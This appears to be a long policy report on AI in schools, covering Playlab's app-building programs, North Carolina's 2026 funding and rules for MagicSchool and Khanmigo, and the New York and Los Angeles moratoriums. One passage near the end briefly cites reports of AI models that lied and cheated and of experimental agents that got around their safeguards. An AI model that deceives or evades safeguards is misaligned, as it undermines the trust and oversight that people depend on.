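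An app like this has real users, which helps explain the excitement but also makes mistakes more serious. A wrong registration deadline could keep someone from voting. The students would have to check every date and ballot measure against official sources, which is good civics work. Someone would have to repeat those checks before the next election, by which time the students who built the app will have graduated.

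### Larger programs

Playlab offers a free curriculum called Student AI Agency to teachers who want to run projects like these. According to Tenkely, it includes build-a-thons, a seven-lesson unit and family activities, and students explore what AI can and can't do as they design, test and refine an app. Playlab's *Super Skills Boost* session prepares people to host a family build night at a school, library or recreation center. Playlab also trains teachers to guide student builders. This training takes 90 minutes, plus a 75-minute introductory workshop, and the teachers' students can then enter the Presidential AI Challenge.

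More than 20,000 students took part in the first Challenge, a White House competition for projects that use AI to address community problems. Karim Meghji, who runs the computer science nonprofit CodeAI, liked that it got students to do something, but asked whether it had connected that activity to "foundational learning". He compared it to physics, where students read a book and then throw rocks in the air. Playlab's seven-lesson curriculum has more room to make that connection than a contest does, though a one-day build-a-thon may have little more than a contest.

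California's community colleges have introduced app building to employees first, whereas North Carolina's cohort includes students from the start. *Design, Build, and Share AI Tools*, from the California Community Colleges Chancellor's Office, describes a private workspace for each college, free to faculty, staff and administrators, with live training and a self-paced course. Colleges that want students to use or build apps have to arrange separate workspaces with Playlab to get the privacy settings right. Starting with employees makes sense because a college can find out how their apps fail before students use them.

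The most ambitious program is AI Lab Schools, which began in July 2026. Over 24 months, 14 schools design new school models around AI or redesign existing ones. One participant is the Levitt Lab, a new public high school in El Segundo, California, that Da Vinci Schools runs with Arizona State University and the economist Steve Levitt. Da Vinci Schools commits in *The Levitt Lab at Da Vinci Connect Selected for National AI Lab* to making its "learning and practices open source". That could be valuable to North Carolina if it includes the failures. But Playlab chose Da Vinci partly for its history of innovation, and the Levitt Lab enrolled its first students only in fall 2026. A method that works there may not work in a school without a university partner or control over its timetable.

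### Whether teachers have the time

Playlab teaches educators to build apps in four 90-minute sessions. They learn to write instructions, plan how to evaluate their apps, try at least three apps by other people and present their own at a showcase. If the resulting app saves a teacher 20 minutes of planning a week, she will need 18 weeks, about half a school year, to recover the six hours she spent in the sessions, not counting the time she spends testing and repairing the app.

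The usual reply is that one person can build for many, which is a good answer for planning tools. Wayside's lesson planner works this way. If one of 30 teachers builds an app that saves each of them 20 minutes a week, together they save ten hours in the first week. But the other 29 get an app that fits their curriculum without the understanding that is supposed to come from making one.

How much class time students lose by building a tool depends on what they would otherwise have been doing. Tenkely suggests that a class studying the environment could build an app to help neighbors sort their recycling. The students would need to learn the local rules, decide which sources to trust and account for how the rules differ from place to place. Most of that work belongs in the unit anyway. By contrast, a math class would do little math during a week spent adjusting its AI tutor's tone.

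### Duplicate apps and bad ones

Playlab's *Teacher Tools* gallery features 87 apps, including a coach that helps teachers understand the standards behind the Illustrative Mathematics curriculum. Schools that use the curriculum may all want such a coach, but they don't each need to build one. A few good, maintained versions would serve them better than hundreds of unmaintained ones. Playlab responds that teachers can find and remix each other's apps. That saves work only if teachers can tell which apps are good, and they can't judge that from a gallery description written by the app's maker.

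Duplication matters much less among students, because they learn by making the app, just as 30 students can each learn by writing an essay on the same novel. Playlab's *Student-Built Apps* makes the same point when it calls these apps proof that making something meaningful is "the best way to understand technology". The gallery shows that students can make apps, but not whether they understood the technology any better afterward.

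Bad apps are a more serious problem, because students like to tackle weighty subjects. At least five of the 22 projects in the Fairfax showcase deal with health. One gives exercises to people recovering from surgery, another predicts the risk of genetic variants linked to cancer, and a third offers "an open ear" to people seeking mental health support. The district warns that the apps are academic prototypes and no substitute for professional medical or mental health care. Playlab's gallery page for Fairfax lists the surgery app without that warning. Lisa O'Masta, who heads the education company Learning.com, also saw many sensitive topics in the Presidential AI Challenge and asked whether students had fully examined the risks.

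Supporters can answer that building an app may be a good exercise even if the app is a poor product. That is right if the school separates classroom exercises from apps meant for use. Students could build the rehabilitation app, test it with the case of a patient whose pain is getting worse, and discuss why its response should have included advice to call his surgeon. They could learn this without publishing the app. Civic Lens is easier to share because its users can open the original articles and judge for themselves.

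### What "open" and "yours" mean

Playlab gives away much of its service, gets support from donors such as Google.org and relies on other companies' models. If a large donor stopped giving or the models became more expensive, Playlab might have to raise prices, cut features or close. A school that had built 200 apps would then want to know what it could keep.

In *Where educators shape AI*, Playlab promises that the work people do on the platform "is always yours". Under its *Terms of Use* (2024), users own what they put in, and Playlab assigns them its rights in what comes out, including for commercial use, as long as they comply with the terms. Users put in an app's instructions and reference files, so the promise appears to cover those too.

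Playlab's terms address ownership only between Playlab and the user. If a teacher builds an app as part of her job and then moves to another district, the terms don't settle whether the app belongs to her or to her old employer. In Playlab's software, "owner" is a permission role. Each app has one owner and is kept in a workspace, usually inside an organization such as a district. A teacher could hold that role without owning the rights to the app. She could also own the rights but lose access when the district closes her account. North Carolina's districts could settle who owns the apps in one written paragraph before anyone starts building.

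Ownership doesn't give users sole use of their data either. Playlab promises never to use student and teacher work to train "outside AI models", but its privacy policy allows it to remove identifying details from personal information, train educational models on the remaining data and keep that data indefinitely.

Playlab is open mostly in who may take part, since people without money or coding skills can build and share apps on it. It describes an "open-source, community-driven approach", but its terms forbid users to try to discover the platform's source code, except where the law allows it, or to copy projects with automated tools. Scratch is more open because its makers publish the code, so others could keep it running if the makers stopped. Playlab also calls itself public infrastructure, though no public body owns it or has a duty to fund it.

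Under its terms, Playlab can raise prices 14 days after posting the increase and end anyone's use of the service with 30 days' notice. It can change the terms at any time, although one clause requires 30 days' notice of changes that materially harm users' rights. It can also transfer the agreement to another organization in a merger or sale, and its privacy policy allows it to transfer users' personal information too. Its liability is limited to $100 or what the user paid over the previous 12 months, whichever is more. Ordinary software companies write similar terms, and a district can negotiate its own agreement to replace them, but Playlab's nonprofit status gives a teacher with a free account no special protection.

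California's agreement offers a little more. The Chancellor's Office says that materials made during the partnership will remain accessible to their creators "for the life of the platform". That should help if the partnership ends, but not if Playlab itself shuts down.

An app's most important parts are easy to move, which is the best reply to the worry about dependence. Playlab's documentation has guides to exporting usage data and documents but lists none for apps. Even so, a teacher can paste her instructions into a file and keep the original references. She usually can't do that with a vendor's finished tool, because the vendor doesn't show her the instructions.

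She would lose the app's memory, its link to the state standards, Playlab's moderation and the settings that let her see students' conversations. That may be tolerable for a simple tutor, but an app that depends on those features might take weeks to replace. A district could find out how much it depends on Playlab by spending an afternoon rebuilding its most-used app on another platform.

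## The case for statewide products, rules and training

Many teachers will never build an app, and the plan North Carolina's legislature adopted in 2026 doesn't require them to. In that year's budget law, S.L. 2026-41, lawmakers paid for schools to use two ready-made products, MagicSchool and Khanmigo, and ordered common rules and training to accompany them. MagicSchool is a commercial set of AI tools that help teachers plan lessons and students understand them. Khanmigo is an AI tutor and teaching assistant from Khan Academy, a nonprofit known for its free online lessons.

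### How schools get MagicSchool

The MagicSchool program covers grades 6 to 12, and public school units choose whether to join. According to the North Carolina General Assembly, a unit can request up to one license for each student, teacher and administrator in those grades.

If requests exceed the money the state has set aside, the Department of Public Instruction must cut every unit's share in the same proportion. If units asked for twice the available money, this district would get half of what it requested and would have to find the rest itself or decide which students go without.

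Units can also spend the money on related training or on rostering software, which creates student accounts from class lists, but this leaves less for licenses. Participating units must use a department-approved single sign-on system, which lets students log in once for all their school software. The budget separately provides a one-time $7 million for ClassLink, one such system, more than it provides in a year for MagicSchool and Khanmigo combined.

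Contracts with MagicSchool last one year. Before signing another, a unit must send the department an evaluation by July 15. The evaluation must cover how many students and teachers used the product, how many AI outputs they generated per month on average, how many moderation flags the system raised, and any identified effect on student outcomes or teacher satisfaction.

The first year started slowly. In early September, NCDPI (2026) still described participation details as "forthcoming". MagicSchool told districts in the fall that they could still join, and scheduled an October webinar on how Onslow County Schools had launched the product districtwide. A unit that starts in November will have about seven months of classroom use to evaluate.

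### Khanmigo, and what the money buys

The Khanmigo program is much the same. It covers the same grades, and units opt in, sign one-year contracts and evaluate the product before renewing. Funding depends on the number of students, teachers and administrators in grades 6 to 12. The North Carolina General Assembly's summary of this program includes no pro rata rule, so it is unclear how the department would divide the money if too many units applied.

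The state also asks for different usage figures. The department will report AI outputs per month for MagicSchool, and minutes and interactions per week for Khanmigo. A teacher may get a whole lesson plan from MagicSchool in one output, while a student working through one problem with Khanmigo may need 15 interactions. Lawmakers won't be able to tell from these numbers which product schools use more.

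NCDPI's *Summary SL2026-41 (SB 257)* (2026) lists $2.5 million for each program and marks both amounts as recurring, so they stay in the budget each year unless lawmakers change them. But Jallow (2026), in *New NC budget keeps Khanmigo contract, but slashes funding*, reported that lawmakers had cut Khanmigo's money from $10 million to $500,000. The $500,000 matches a separate, one-time item for the Lighthouse Math Project, in which Wake Technical Community College and the Wake County schools are to prepare more high school students for college math. Carolina Journal's *Education bills that stalled in committee reappear in new budget* (2026) also gives $2.5 million for the grant program.

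North Carolina's public schools have about 1.5 million students. If they are spread evenly across the thirteen grades, roughly 800,000 are in grades 6 to 12. Each program then comes to about $3 per student a year, or about $6 for both, before any money goes to teacher licenses. A predecessor bill, the North Carolina General Assembly's *An Act to Establish the AI Academic Support Grant Program* (2025), sought $10,060,560 a year for Khanmigo alone, or about $12.50 per student.

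If a license cost $10, $2.5 million would buy 250,000, enough for less than a third of the students. The "statewide access" that MagicSchool advertises can cover every eligible student only if the price is very low, many school units don't take part, or districts add their own money.

### The rules that became law

Most of the accompanying rules first appeared in House Bill 301, *Social Media & AI Safety* (North Carolina General Assembly, 2026). The Senate supported it unanimously, and Dana Jones, a Republican there, called it "common sense guardrails" (Taylor and Denning, *Putting guardrails on AI in education*, 2026). But on June 23 the House voted 111 to 0 to reject the Senate's version (North Carolina General Assembly, *House Roll Call Vote Transcript for Roll Call #723*, 2026). Lawmakers instead put the AI provisions into the budget as Section 7.39.

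That section leaves out the bill's limits on social media. House Bill 301 would have barred children under 14 from having accounts on platforms it defined as addictive, and required a parent's consent at 14 and 15. In *NC bill blurs AI policy, social media rules*, King thought the AI education provision made sense but objected to combining two such different subjects. The budget separated them but left somewhat less room for public debate. Robert Luebke of the John Locke Foundation, a conservative think tank in Raleigh, told Carolina Journal that putting major legislation into a budget "short-circuits the democratic process".

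The North Carolina General Assembly describes four main requirements in Section 7.39. The State Board of Education must add AI literacy to the computer science standards and update the AI literacy part every two years. The Department of Public Instruction must write a model AI policy, and each public school unit must then adopt its own. The department must create a framework for judging AI tools on data privacy and security, fit with the state's course of study, and accessibility. The Friday Institute, an education research center at North Carolina State University, must produce ten hours of self-paced online training, which every teacher in a district, charter or laboratory school must complete.

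| Date | What is due |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | The department finishes its model AI policy |
| January 15, 2027 | Every public school unit has access to the model policy |
| June 30, 2027 | Every unit adopts an AI policy, and the Friday Institute has the training ready |
| July 15, 2027 | Units using MagicSchool or Khanmigo under the programs submit their first evaluations |
| April 1, 2028 | The North Carolina Collaboratory, a research body at UNC-Chapel Hill, reports on the effectiveness of both products |
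| June 30, 2028 | All teachers finish the training |
| 2028-29 school year | Schools implement the new AI literacy standards |

The same policy deadlines apply to charter schools, as the *2026 State Budget and Legislative Update* (2026) reminds their leaders.

The order is awkward because the two product programs took effect in July 2026, a year before units need to have a policy and two years before teachers must finish the training. A student who began grade 11 in fall 2026 could use MagicSchool for two years and graduate before the new standards are used in classrooms. Playlab told its Tennessee schools to invest in AI literacy and training before expanding, which is more sensible. A North Carolina unit can do the same by adopting a policy early and training the first teachers before it gives their students accounts.

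House Bill 301 is more detailed than the General Assembly's summary of the enacted section, so it is a useful guide to what lawmakers had in mind, though not proof of what the law requires. Under the bill, students would learn about AI's limits, how to verify its output, privacy, ethical use and safety with chatbots. The training would be "tool-agnostic", meaning not built around one product, and would cover topics including invented facts, bias, academic integrity, redesigning assessments and keeping records of prompts.

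None of the bill's training topics involves making an AI tool, so a teacher could benefit from both the course and a building program. But the bill measures training in "seat time", and ten hours of it may produce little skill if teachers just click through the modules. The state could learn more by giving teachers a flawed AI lesson plan before and after the course and counting the mistakes they find. The North Carolina General Assembly gave the Friday Institute until the end of the 2027-28 fiscal year to spend its $400,000 for the work, which leaves time for such a trial.

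### What the state had already done

The Department of Public Instruction published guidance on generative AI for schools in January 2024 and regularly updates its AI guidebook. The guidance was advisory, but the 2026 law makes part of it mandatory by requiring every unit to have a policy.

In September 2025, NCDPI (2025) announced that North Carolina would be the first state to join the AI Innovation Index, a project of the nonprofit AI for Equity. Participating school units give staff and students a survey of four closed-ended questions twice a year, and senior leaders assess their own progress. The department wants to use the results to measure AI literacy. Four questions can track how often people use AI or how confident they feel, but they can hardly show whether a student would notice a false answer. Because participation is voluntary, the results may also overrepresent districts that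 are already interested in AI.

The state has also supported student projects. NCDPI's *AI Resources* page lists ten finalist teams in a statewide AI "Solve-A-Thon", in which students proposed or built solutions. A team from Cabarrus County won. The same page advertised an April 2026 webinar, "Your AI, Your Way", on getting more from MagicSchool, so some North Carolina schools were probably using the product before the legislature paid for it.

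According to NCDPI, the budget ended an $800,000 grant program for coding and mobile app development, which had supported 17 districts and one charter school in 2024-25. But it also created a $2 million after-school robotics program and gave $4.5 million to SparkNC, a nonprofit that runs high-tech learning labs with schools. Lawmakers evidently didn't object to students making things, but for classroom AI they put the named, recurring funding into products that someone else had designed.

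### Why finished products appeal

A program like Playlab's helps the schools that join it, but lawmakers have to think about every school, including those in a small rural district where one person runs the network, repairs laptops and answers privacy questions. That district may never send a team to a Playlab cohort, but it can request MagicSchool licenses on the same terms as Charlotte.

One product is also easier to examine than thousands of apps. State privacy specialists could review MagicSchool's data practices once and share their findings with every district, so that districts wouldn't have to do the work themselves or skip it. The legislature didn't create a single statewide contract, though, so each participating unit signs its own, and districts with better lawyers may get better protection. The department contracts directly only for schools in the juvenile justice system, which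 can have up to 500 licenses for each product. To get the full benefit of a common review, the department should give all units the same contract terms, including a duty to report failures and limits on how long the vendor keeps student conversations.

Finished products spare teachers a lot of design work. The teacher with the fractions helper had to find and fix its loopholes herself, and very few teachers will run hundreds of tests on one homework app. A company can run thousands and spread the cost across its many customers.

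But that testing helps districts only if the company does it and shares the results. MagicSchool offers research and independent ratings on privacy and safety, along with training, oversight for district leaders and materials aligned with North Carolina's standards. A district should also ask how often the student tutor gives away answers, in which subjects and grades, and with which version of the language model. Teachers usually can't read a finished product's instructions, so they depend on what the company discloses.

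### Naming vendors in the law

Michael Lee, the Republican senator who led the push for Khanmigo, defended naming Khan Academy without competitive bids. He argued that state officials had spent years evaluating the platform, according to *NC lawmakers defend AI earmark* (Jallow, 2026). Sophia Chitlik, a Democratic senator, replied that she was struggling to find evidence that the platform was a better investment than $10 million of "instructional assistance".

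Chitlik's comparison is fair, but the enacted sums wouldn't pay for many people. A new teacher's base salary is $48,000, and the state adds 26.1% for retirement and $8,925 for health insurance, for a total of about $69,500. The $5 million a year for both products would pay for about 72 new teachers, fewer than one for each of the state's 115 school districts. Cost per student is therefore a weaker objection than the lack of published evidence, though this doesn't prove that the software is worth buying.

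The bigger problem is that lawmakers chose the products before the department had a framework for judging them. The same law requires the department to set criteria, publish a list of the tools it has reviewed and encourage schools to adopt them. Yet the money set aside for MagicSchool must be spent on MagicSchool and its associated training and rostering, even if another product does better in the review. Units can decline to renew after a year, which gives them some leverage. But a unit that leaves loses the funding, so it may keep a mediocre product rather than have none.

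The legislature could fix this without abandoning finished products by letting units spend the money on any AI tool that meets the department's standards, including MagicSchool and Khanmigo. Small districts could still take the default, and a district with a good reason to prefer another tool, such as Playlab, could spend its share on that.

### Access and use

Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, provided some of the best evidence that giving students access to a tool doesn't mean they will use it. "For a lot of students, it was a non-event," he said of Khanmigo in an April 2026 interview with the education news site Chalkbeat, which Jallow quotes. He added that these students just didn't use it much. Trials of AI tutoring can test whether students learn from a product when they use it, but the product can't help students who don't.

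The required reports should at least reveal this problem. If a district has 4,000 licenses and 600 students who used Khanmigo, the legislature can see that most of the licenses went unused. Averages could still mislead, though. If 100 of those 600 students use it for an hour a week and the other 500 for three minutes, the average is 12.5 minutes, which is far from what either group does. Districts should report how many students use a product regularly and whether those students were already doing well.

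The reports may be less informative about learning, because the phrase "any identified impact" on student outcomes lets each unit choose how to look for one. The students who use Khanmigo most may have higher grades simply because they are also the ones who do all their homework. The Collaboratory's 2028 study could be much stronger if the pro rata rule leaves some schools with fewer licenses than they want, because a district could then assign the licenses to classes by lottery and compare the results. The district would have to plan the lottery before handing out the licenses.

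Finished products and tools for building are also less separate than they appear in the debate. MagicSchool lets a teacher set up a chatbot for students with her own directions, and it promotes "educator flexibility" along with district oversight. A teacher who writes those directions faces some of the same choices as a Playlab builder. She has less control over the model and other features, but for many lessons she won't need more. Playlab adds the most when students make the tool, or when a teacher needs to see and change how it works.

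### Playlab under the state's rules

A unit's AI policy must cover how students and staff use AI for educational purposes, which includes both building and using Playlab apps. The framework for judging tools almost certainly covers Playlab too. House Bill 301 applies its version to "generative artificial intelligence-powered educational tools", and the version the North Carolina General Assembly enacted uses nearly the same words.

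It is harder to say whether each app counts as a separate tool. The fractions helper fits the description as well as MagicSchool does. But the department must publish a list of every such tool in use in public school units, and if a cohort's students made 2,000 apps, including them all would make the list useless to parents. Listing only "Playlab" would be too general. The department could review the platform's privacy and security once, but accessibility and fit with state standards depend on the individual app. A platform can pass review while an app on it teaches the wrong method or uses language that half the class can't read.

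A reasonable solution would be for the state to review Playlab as a platform and for districts to keep lists of apps used beyond a single class, with a named person responsible for each app. Short-lived student projects could stay off those lists. The department can clarify this soon, because its model policy has to define "AI tools".

Neither the bill nor the General Assembly's summary requires the state to review a tool before schools use it, so the Playlab cohort doesn't have to wait for a review. But a district could accidentally block the cohort's work by adopting a policy that allows only products from an approved list. Cohort districts have until June 30, 2027, to write a better policy. By then they should have months of experience with questions that a model policy may miss, such as who may publish a student's app and whether classmates can read what others type into it.

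### Using both

A district can sensibly use a finished product for common needs and Playlab for projects where students or teachers learn something by building the tool, or where no existing product fits. The state would help pay for MagicSchool in grades 6 to 12, but MagicSchool charges extra for kindergarten to grade 5. The district would need separate funding for any Playlab costs.

A district with two systems also has to manage two sets of alerts, permissions and privacy terms, and federal privacy law applies to student records in both. If nobody has time to read the moderation flags from MagicSchool, adding Playlab will make supervision worse. A small district might do better to start with one product and let a single class try building its own AI tools.

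The teacher with the fractions helper could start by sending Khanmigo her saved test messages, including the one about checking finished work. If Khanmigo withholds the answer, gives clear hints and works with the methods she teaches, she can use it and spend her time on something else. Her students might still build their own fractions tutors and try to get each other's tutors to reveal the answer.

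## The case for restricting AI in classrooms

In September 2026, New York City barred student-facing generative AI through grade 8, and on the same day Los Angeles blocked it for students in all grades. Generative AI produces new text, images or other content on request. It includes the language model inside every Playlab app, so a grade 7 teacher in New York City couldn't give her students the fractions helper. Merod (2026) reported in *A summer of AI bans in schools* that grassroots groups of parents, teachers and other residents had pushed for both decisions. They did so amid public concern about students' data and well-being, and doubts that AI improves learning.

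### What the districts restricted

New York's moratorium lasts for the 2026-27 school year. It affects nearly 600,000 students, about two-thirds of the city's enrollment, according to *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026), from the NYC Mayor's Office. The city also bans, in every grade, companion chatbots that simulate a friend or partner.

High school students may use some AI. All of them must take two 45-minute lessons a year on how it works and where it goes wrong, and up to 50,000 can join one of five pilots under a trained teacher's supervision. Playlab is one of the five and is limited to two assignments per marking period. The city makes exceptions for assistive technology, multilingual learners and career programs such as computer science.

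In *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*, New York City Public Schools rules out AI for grading, monitoring behavior or deciding which students to promote. Teachers can still use approved AI tools to plan lessons.

This was a sharp change from March, when the district's draft guidance let individual teachers decide on most student use. Schools Chancellor Kamar Samuels later admitted the draft "missed the mark", according to Tech Policy Press's *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*. News 12 New York reported that 29 City Council members had signed a letter calling for an immediate pause.

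The Los Angeles restriction covers more grades but is simpler. Filtering software blocks AI tools on district-issued laptops and tablets for an estimated 378,000 students. Previously, students aged 13 and over could use AI under supervision after completing a lesson on digital citizenship. Dale reported in *LAUSD students barred from AI use* that the change surprised parents and even school board members. Kelly Gonez, who chairs the board's AI committee, broadly agreed with the pause but didn't expect it to last forever.

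Other districts have followed or acted separately. Frederick County's school board voted 6-1 in October to restrict AI from pre-kindergarten through grade 12, weeks after the district introduced Google's Gemini, according to TechSpot's *School district makes dramatic U-turn on AI* (2026). *The largest US school districts restrict student AI use* (Sequeira, 2026) lists districts in Colorado, Kansas, Minnesota, Texas and Washington that have blocked or limited tools such as ChatGPT, though some allow approved platforms under a teacher's supervision. A new Utah law bans screens in classrooms from kindergarten to grade 3, except for computer science and testing, Scientific American reported.

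### Who wants restrictions, and for how long

Advocates of restricting AI want different things. In New York, Leonie Haimson's petition, *Please enact a two-year moratorium on the use of generative AI*, asked for a pause twice as long as the city's one-year policy. It would stop new contracts for products that use AI and pause existing products that students use directly or that mine their data, including AI built into a curriculum. Mayor Zohran Mamdani said he would extend the city's policy if the results warranted it.

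Illinois Families for Public Schools wants Chicago to ban AI for teachers as well as students. *Should Chicago's school board ban AI for three years?* (Koumpilova, 2026) describes the group's pledge for school board candidates, which about half signed, according to Sequeira. The new 21-member board doesn't take office until January 2027, so the pledge isn't policy.

Schools Beyond Screens, a parents' group, campaigned for the Los Angeles moratorium. One of its members, Sandra Martinez Roe, told Education Week that the district should spend its money on nurses, therapists and teaching assistants. "We need humans," she said. Her objection would apply even if AI tutors worked fairly well, because money spent on them can't also pay for staff. In December, members in Baltimore were also pressing their city's schools to change their technology policy, as Lora (2026) reported in *Baltimore parents,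 teachers join national push to ban AI in schools*.

Teachers' unions have also been wary. Taitt reports in *No AI until high school* that Michael Mulgrew, president of New York City's teachers' union, called AI "a very dangerous thing" and said schools should avoid new products until someone has properly vetted them.

### Learning takes effort

Samuels made the main argument at the press conference where he and Mamdani announced the policy (NYC Mayor's Office transcript, 2026). He said children learn by getting hard problems wrong and trying again: "That struggle isn't a flaw in the system — it is learning."

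Suppose a student calculates −3/4 + 5/6 by adding the numerators and the denominators, and gets 2/10. If she draws the fractions on a number line, she can see that her answer is too big and start to wonder why. If a chatbot gives her the correct answer, 1/12, she can finish her homework without any reason to question her method. The problem is older than ChatGPT. Jabari Brisport, a state senator who used to teach middle school math, recalled Photomath, an app from the 2010s that solved a problem from a photograph and showed every step.

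A tutor that withholds answers should do less harm, but the fractions helper showed how easily such a tutor can fail, and students may not notice when it does. Assembly Member Jo Anne Simon talked to students testing the New York pilots who didn't want AI to give them answers, but she doubted that young people could always tell help from having the work done for them.

Still, not all effort is useful. A student who spends 20 minutes stuck because she can't read the question in English learns hardly any math from it. New York acknowledges this by making exceptions for multilingual learners and students with disabilities.

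### Who has to prove that it works

Mamdani said he had yet to see a study showing that AI benefits elementary or middle school students, except research sponsored by companies that stand to profit. In its summary of *Welcome to the 'Wild West' of AI in schools* (Gaines, 2026), NPR likewise calls research on how AI can help students "extremely limited". Advocates conclude that vendors should have to show a benefit before schools give their products to children. That is a reasonable rule because children can't decline to take part in compulsory schooling.

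New York itself doesn't fully follow the rule. Its standard software review covers privacy and security, and the district says it is still building the capacity to judge whether a tool helps students learn. It approved the five pilots while still developing what it calls a "limited evaluation plan" for them.

The moratorium may not produce much evidence either. If every class through grade 8 stops using AI at once, the city will have no classes in those grades that still use it for comparison. The high school pilots go to schools that apply, and those schools may have more enthusiastic teachers than others. The city could learn more by choosing randomly among similar applicants, but it would still learn little about how an AI tutor works for 12-year-olds.

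### Conversations with a machine

Some objections would remain even if AI raised test scores. Nicki Petrossi, co-founder of the Tech-Safe Learning Coalition, told Axios about a parent whose five-year-old still believed in the Tooth Fairy and was being asked to interact with chatbots (*AI backlash comes to the classroom*, 2026). A child that young may well think the chatbot is a person. City Council Member Lincoln Restler said he had received dozens of complaints from parents whose children were learning to read by talking to AI programs.

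In a Center for Democracy & Technology survey of older students, reported by News From The States, half said that using AI in class made them feel less connected to their teacher. That matters to advocates who think the relationship with a teacher is a large part of what school is for, though feeling less connected isn't proof of harm.

Privacy is another concern. Scientific American cites a Utah State Board of Education investigation, which found that 61% of educational software with data privacy agreements shared student data with third parties and 36% shared it with advertisers. The investigation covered educational software in general, but students may reveal much more to a chatbot than to a spelling game.

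Simon also cited a report on OpenAI models that lied and cheated. *What Playgrounds Can Teach Us About AI in Schools*, an October 2026 EdSurge essay by Nathan Kraai, mentions a similar incident in which experimental AI agents got around their safeguards. Kraai is director of innovation at a Massachusetts school for boys in grades 4 to 9. He points out that students don't encounter those systems in an educational chatbot, but he understands why parents aren't reassured. The incident is a better reason to distrust developers' assurances than to oppose a fractions tutor.

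### Whether a school can change its mind

Brisport noted that New York banned phones in schools after more than a decade of evidence of harm, and he was glad the city hadn't waited as long with AI. Removing a product is disruptive once schools have bought it and planned lessons around it. New York is discontinuing more than 38 previously allowed programs or disabling their AI features, and schools lose the whole product if its AI can't be turned off. An expert quoted by Education Week (2026) said that generative AI is now in so many products that "it's hard to disentangle".

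Yet Los Angeles blocked AI on its devices with a web filter, and Frederick County turned against AI within weeks. The software seems easier to remove than the argument implies. Lost learning is harder to recover, because a student who lets a chatbot write her paragraphs throughout grade 4 can't get that year of practice back.

A young student, by contrast, may lose very little by waiting. Kraai is almost certain that seventh graders who go without chatbots for a year will be able to use them later. This supports New York's decision to treat younger students differently, but it is a much weaker argument for Chicago's proposed three-year ban, because a student in grade 10 when that ban began would graduate before it ended.

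### What the polls can and can't settle

In an NPR/Ipsos poll of K-12 teachers released in June 2026, 55% believed that AI was viewed as a shortcut for students to avoid work, and 54% said it made critical thinking harder to learn. However, 78% agreed that their school's curriculum should include teaching responsible use of AI. ABC11's *NC educators navigate AI's role in education* (2026) gives these results without the sample size or the full questions.

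Since 78% and 54% add up to 132%, at least 32% of the teachers must have agreed both that schools should teach responsible use and that AI makes critical thinking harder to learn. Those teachers might support a ban in grade 4 and an AI course in grade 10, so they can't be counted as simply for or against restricting AI.

Parents' views are harder to establish. Petrossi told Axios that "you won't find a parent who's not concerned about this", but she is a campaigner, and a concerned parent may still not want a ban. Schools Beyond Screens has 2,000 members in the Los Angeles area, according to the Washington Examiner's *Los Angeles schools take the lead in issuing classroom screen time limits*, but that doesn't show what most families in such a large district want.

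### Students already have AI at home

The most practical objection to the bans is that students can still use AI at home. Los Angeles can't stop students from using AI for schoolwork on their own devices unless they sign in with a district profile. When a reporter asked about cheating at home in New York, Samuels talked about supporting teachers and talking with parents. Ross (2026), in *What Do the NYC and LAUSD AI Moratoriums Mean*, argues that teaching students when to use AI may therefore matter more than restricting it.

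Supporters of restrictions can answer that if students have AI all evening, they need school to be a place where they practice without it. Lee Krempel, who teaches grade 12 English in Baltimore, requires pen and paper for many assignments and explains to his students the research on relying too much on AI.

A ban can leave students with too little guidance on AI. New York's two required lessons total 90 minutes a year and don't start until high school. Massachusetts supports a pilot AI curriculum for grades 8 to 12, but grade 8 is the last grade New York's moratorium covers. Students can learn some AI literacy without using AI themselves. For example, a grade 6 teacher could print two chatbot answers about the water cycle, one of them wrong, and ask her class to find the mistake.

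### The playground

Kraai grew up with a 12-foot metal slide, which his father sometimes sprayed with glass cleaner to make it faster. Playgrounds later became safer, and researchers began to ask whether adults had removed too much. Kraai distinguishes hazards, which children can't reasonably be expected to recognize or handle, from risks, which they can learn to judge and manage. Concrete under a climbing frame is a hazard, while the frame's height is a risk that children may benefit from.

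By analogy, schools should remove AI's hazards and let students practice with the risks while adults are nearby. The OECD's *Designing safe AI systems for education* (2026) makes a similar comparison to blunt scissors for young children and chemistry labs that stay locked until students are trained. Kraai doesn't think the analogy settles when children should start using AI. He also wants them to work on a question before they see an answer, and to develop their own writing voice before a machine offers to improve it.

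Unlike a child who misjudges a slide, a child who believes a chatbot's false answer may never discover the mistake, so she gets no practice in judging such answers. This weakness in the comparison favors restriction, because by Kraai's own definition an error that a 12-year-old can't recognize is a hazard. Supervised use teaches judgment only if someone helps students see the errors, for example by having them check the chatbot's answers against a textbook.

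### Does the objection reach Playlab?

How the New York and Los Angeles rules and the Chicago pledge apply to Playlab depends on who builds the app and who uses it. The table applies them to three uses of Playlab.

| Use of Playlab | New York, through grade 8 | New York high schools | Los Angeles | Chicago pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher builds an app for her own planning | Allowed with an approved tool | Allowed with an approved tool | Outside the student ban | Banned |
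| Students use a teacher's app | Banned | Pilot classes only | Blocked on district devices | Banned |
| Students build apps | Banned | Perhaps, in a pilot or career course | Blocked on district devices | Banned |

The argument about effort barely applies to a teacher who builds a lesson planner, because her students never use it. She could still cause problems by pasting in student records or trusting a bad plan. In New York, she also couldn't use an app to grade essays, even if she had written its instructions herself.

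Nearly every objection to AI in classrooms applies when students use an app their teacher built. A teacher's good intentions don't make the language model more reliable, and students can depend on a teacher's tutoring app as heavily as on a commercial one.

The argument for restriction is hardest to apply to students who build apps, because they have to decide what a good hint is and look for ways their app could fail, which is the kind of effort Samuels wants to protect. Classmates who try to break the app also expose its errors. But a student could ask a chatbot to write the instructions and skip most of the thinking. The privacy concerns remain, and the youngest builders may not be able to judge what their app produces.

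New York's approval of Playlab is a limited endorsement of students building AI tools. The district chose pilots partly for tools that teach teachers to make their own AI tools for students. On Playlab, students are to use apps made for particular assignments and examine the output for bias and reasoning. Students develop their own AI solutions in a different pilot, Intel AI-Ready Schools. Mamdani also promised that none of the pilots were chatbots and that the city wasn't introducing "ChatGPT, Claude or anything similar". That is hard to reconcile with Playlab, where many apps are conversational and the default model in May 2026 was a version of Claude.

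### The debate in North Carolina

Meredith Ward Hill, the emerging technologies consultant at North Carolina's education department, told ABC11 that the goal was AI awareness in elementary school, literacy in middle school and fluency in high school. Teaching awareness needn't involve a chatbot, so the elementary school goal is compatible with New York's limits, but a middle school student building apps in the Playlab cohort would conflict with them.

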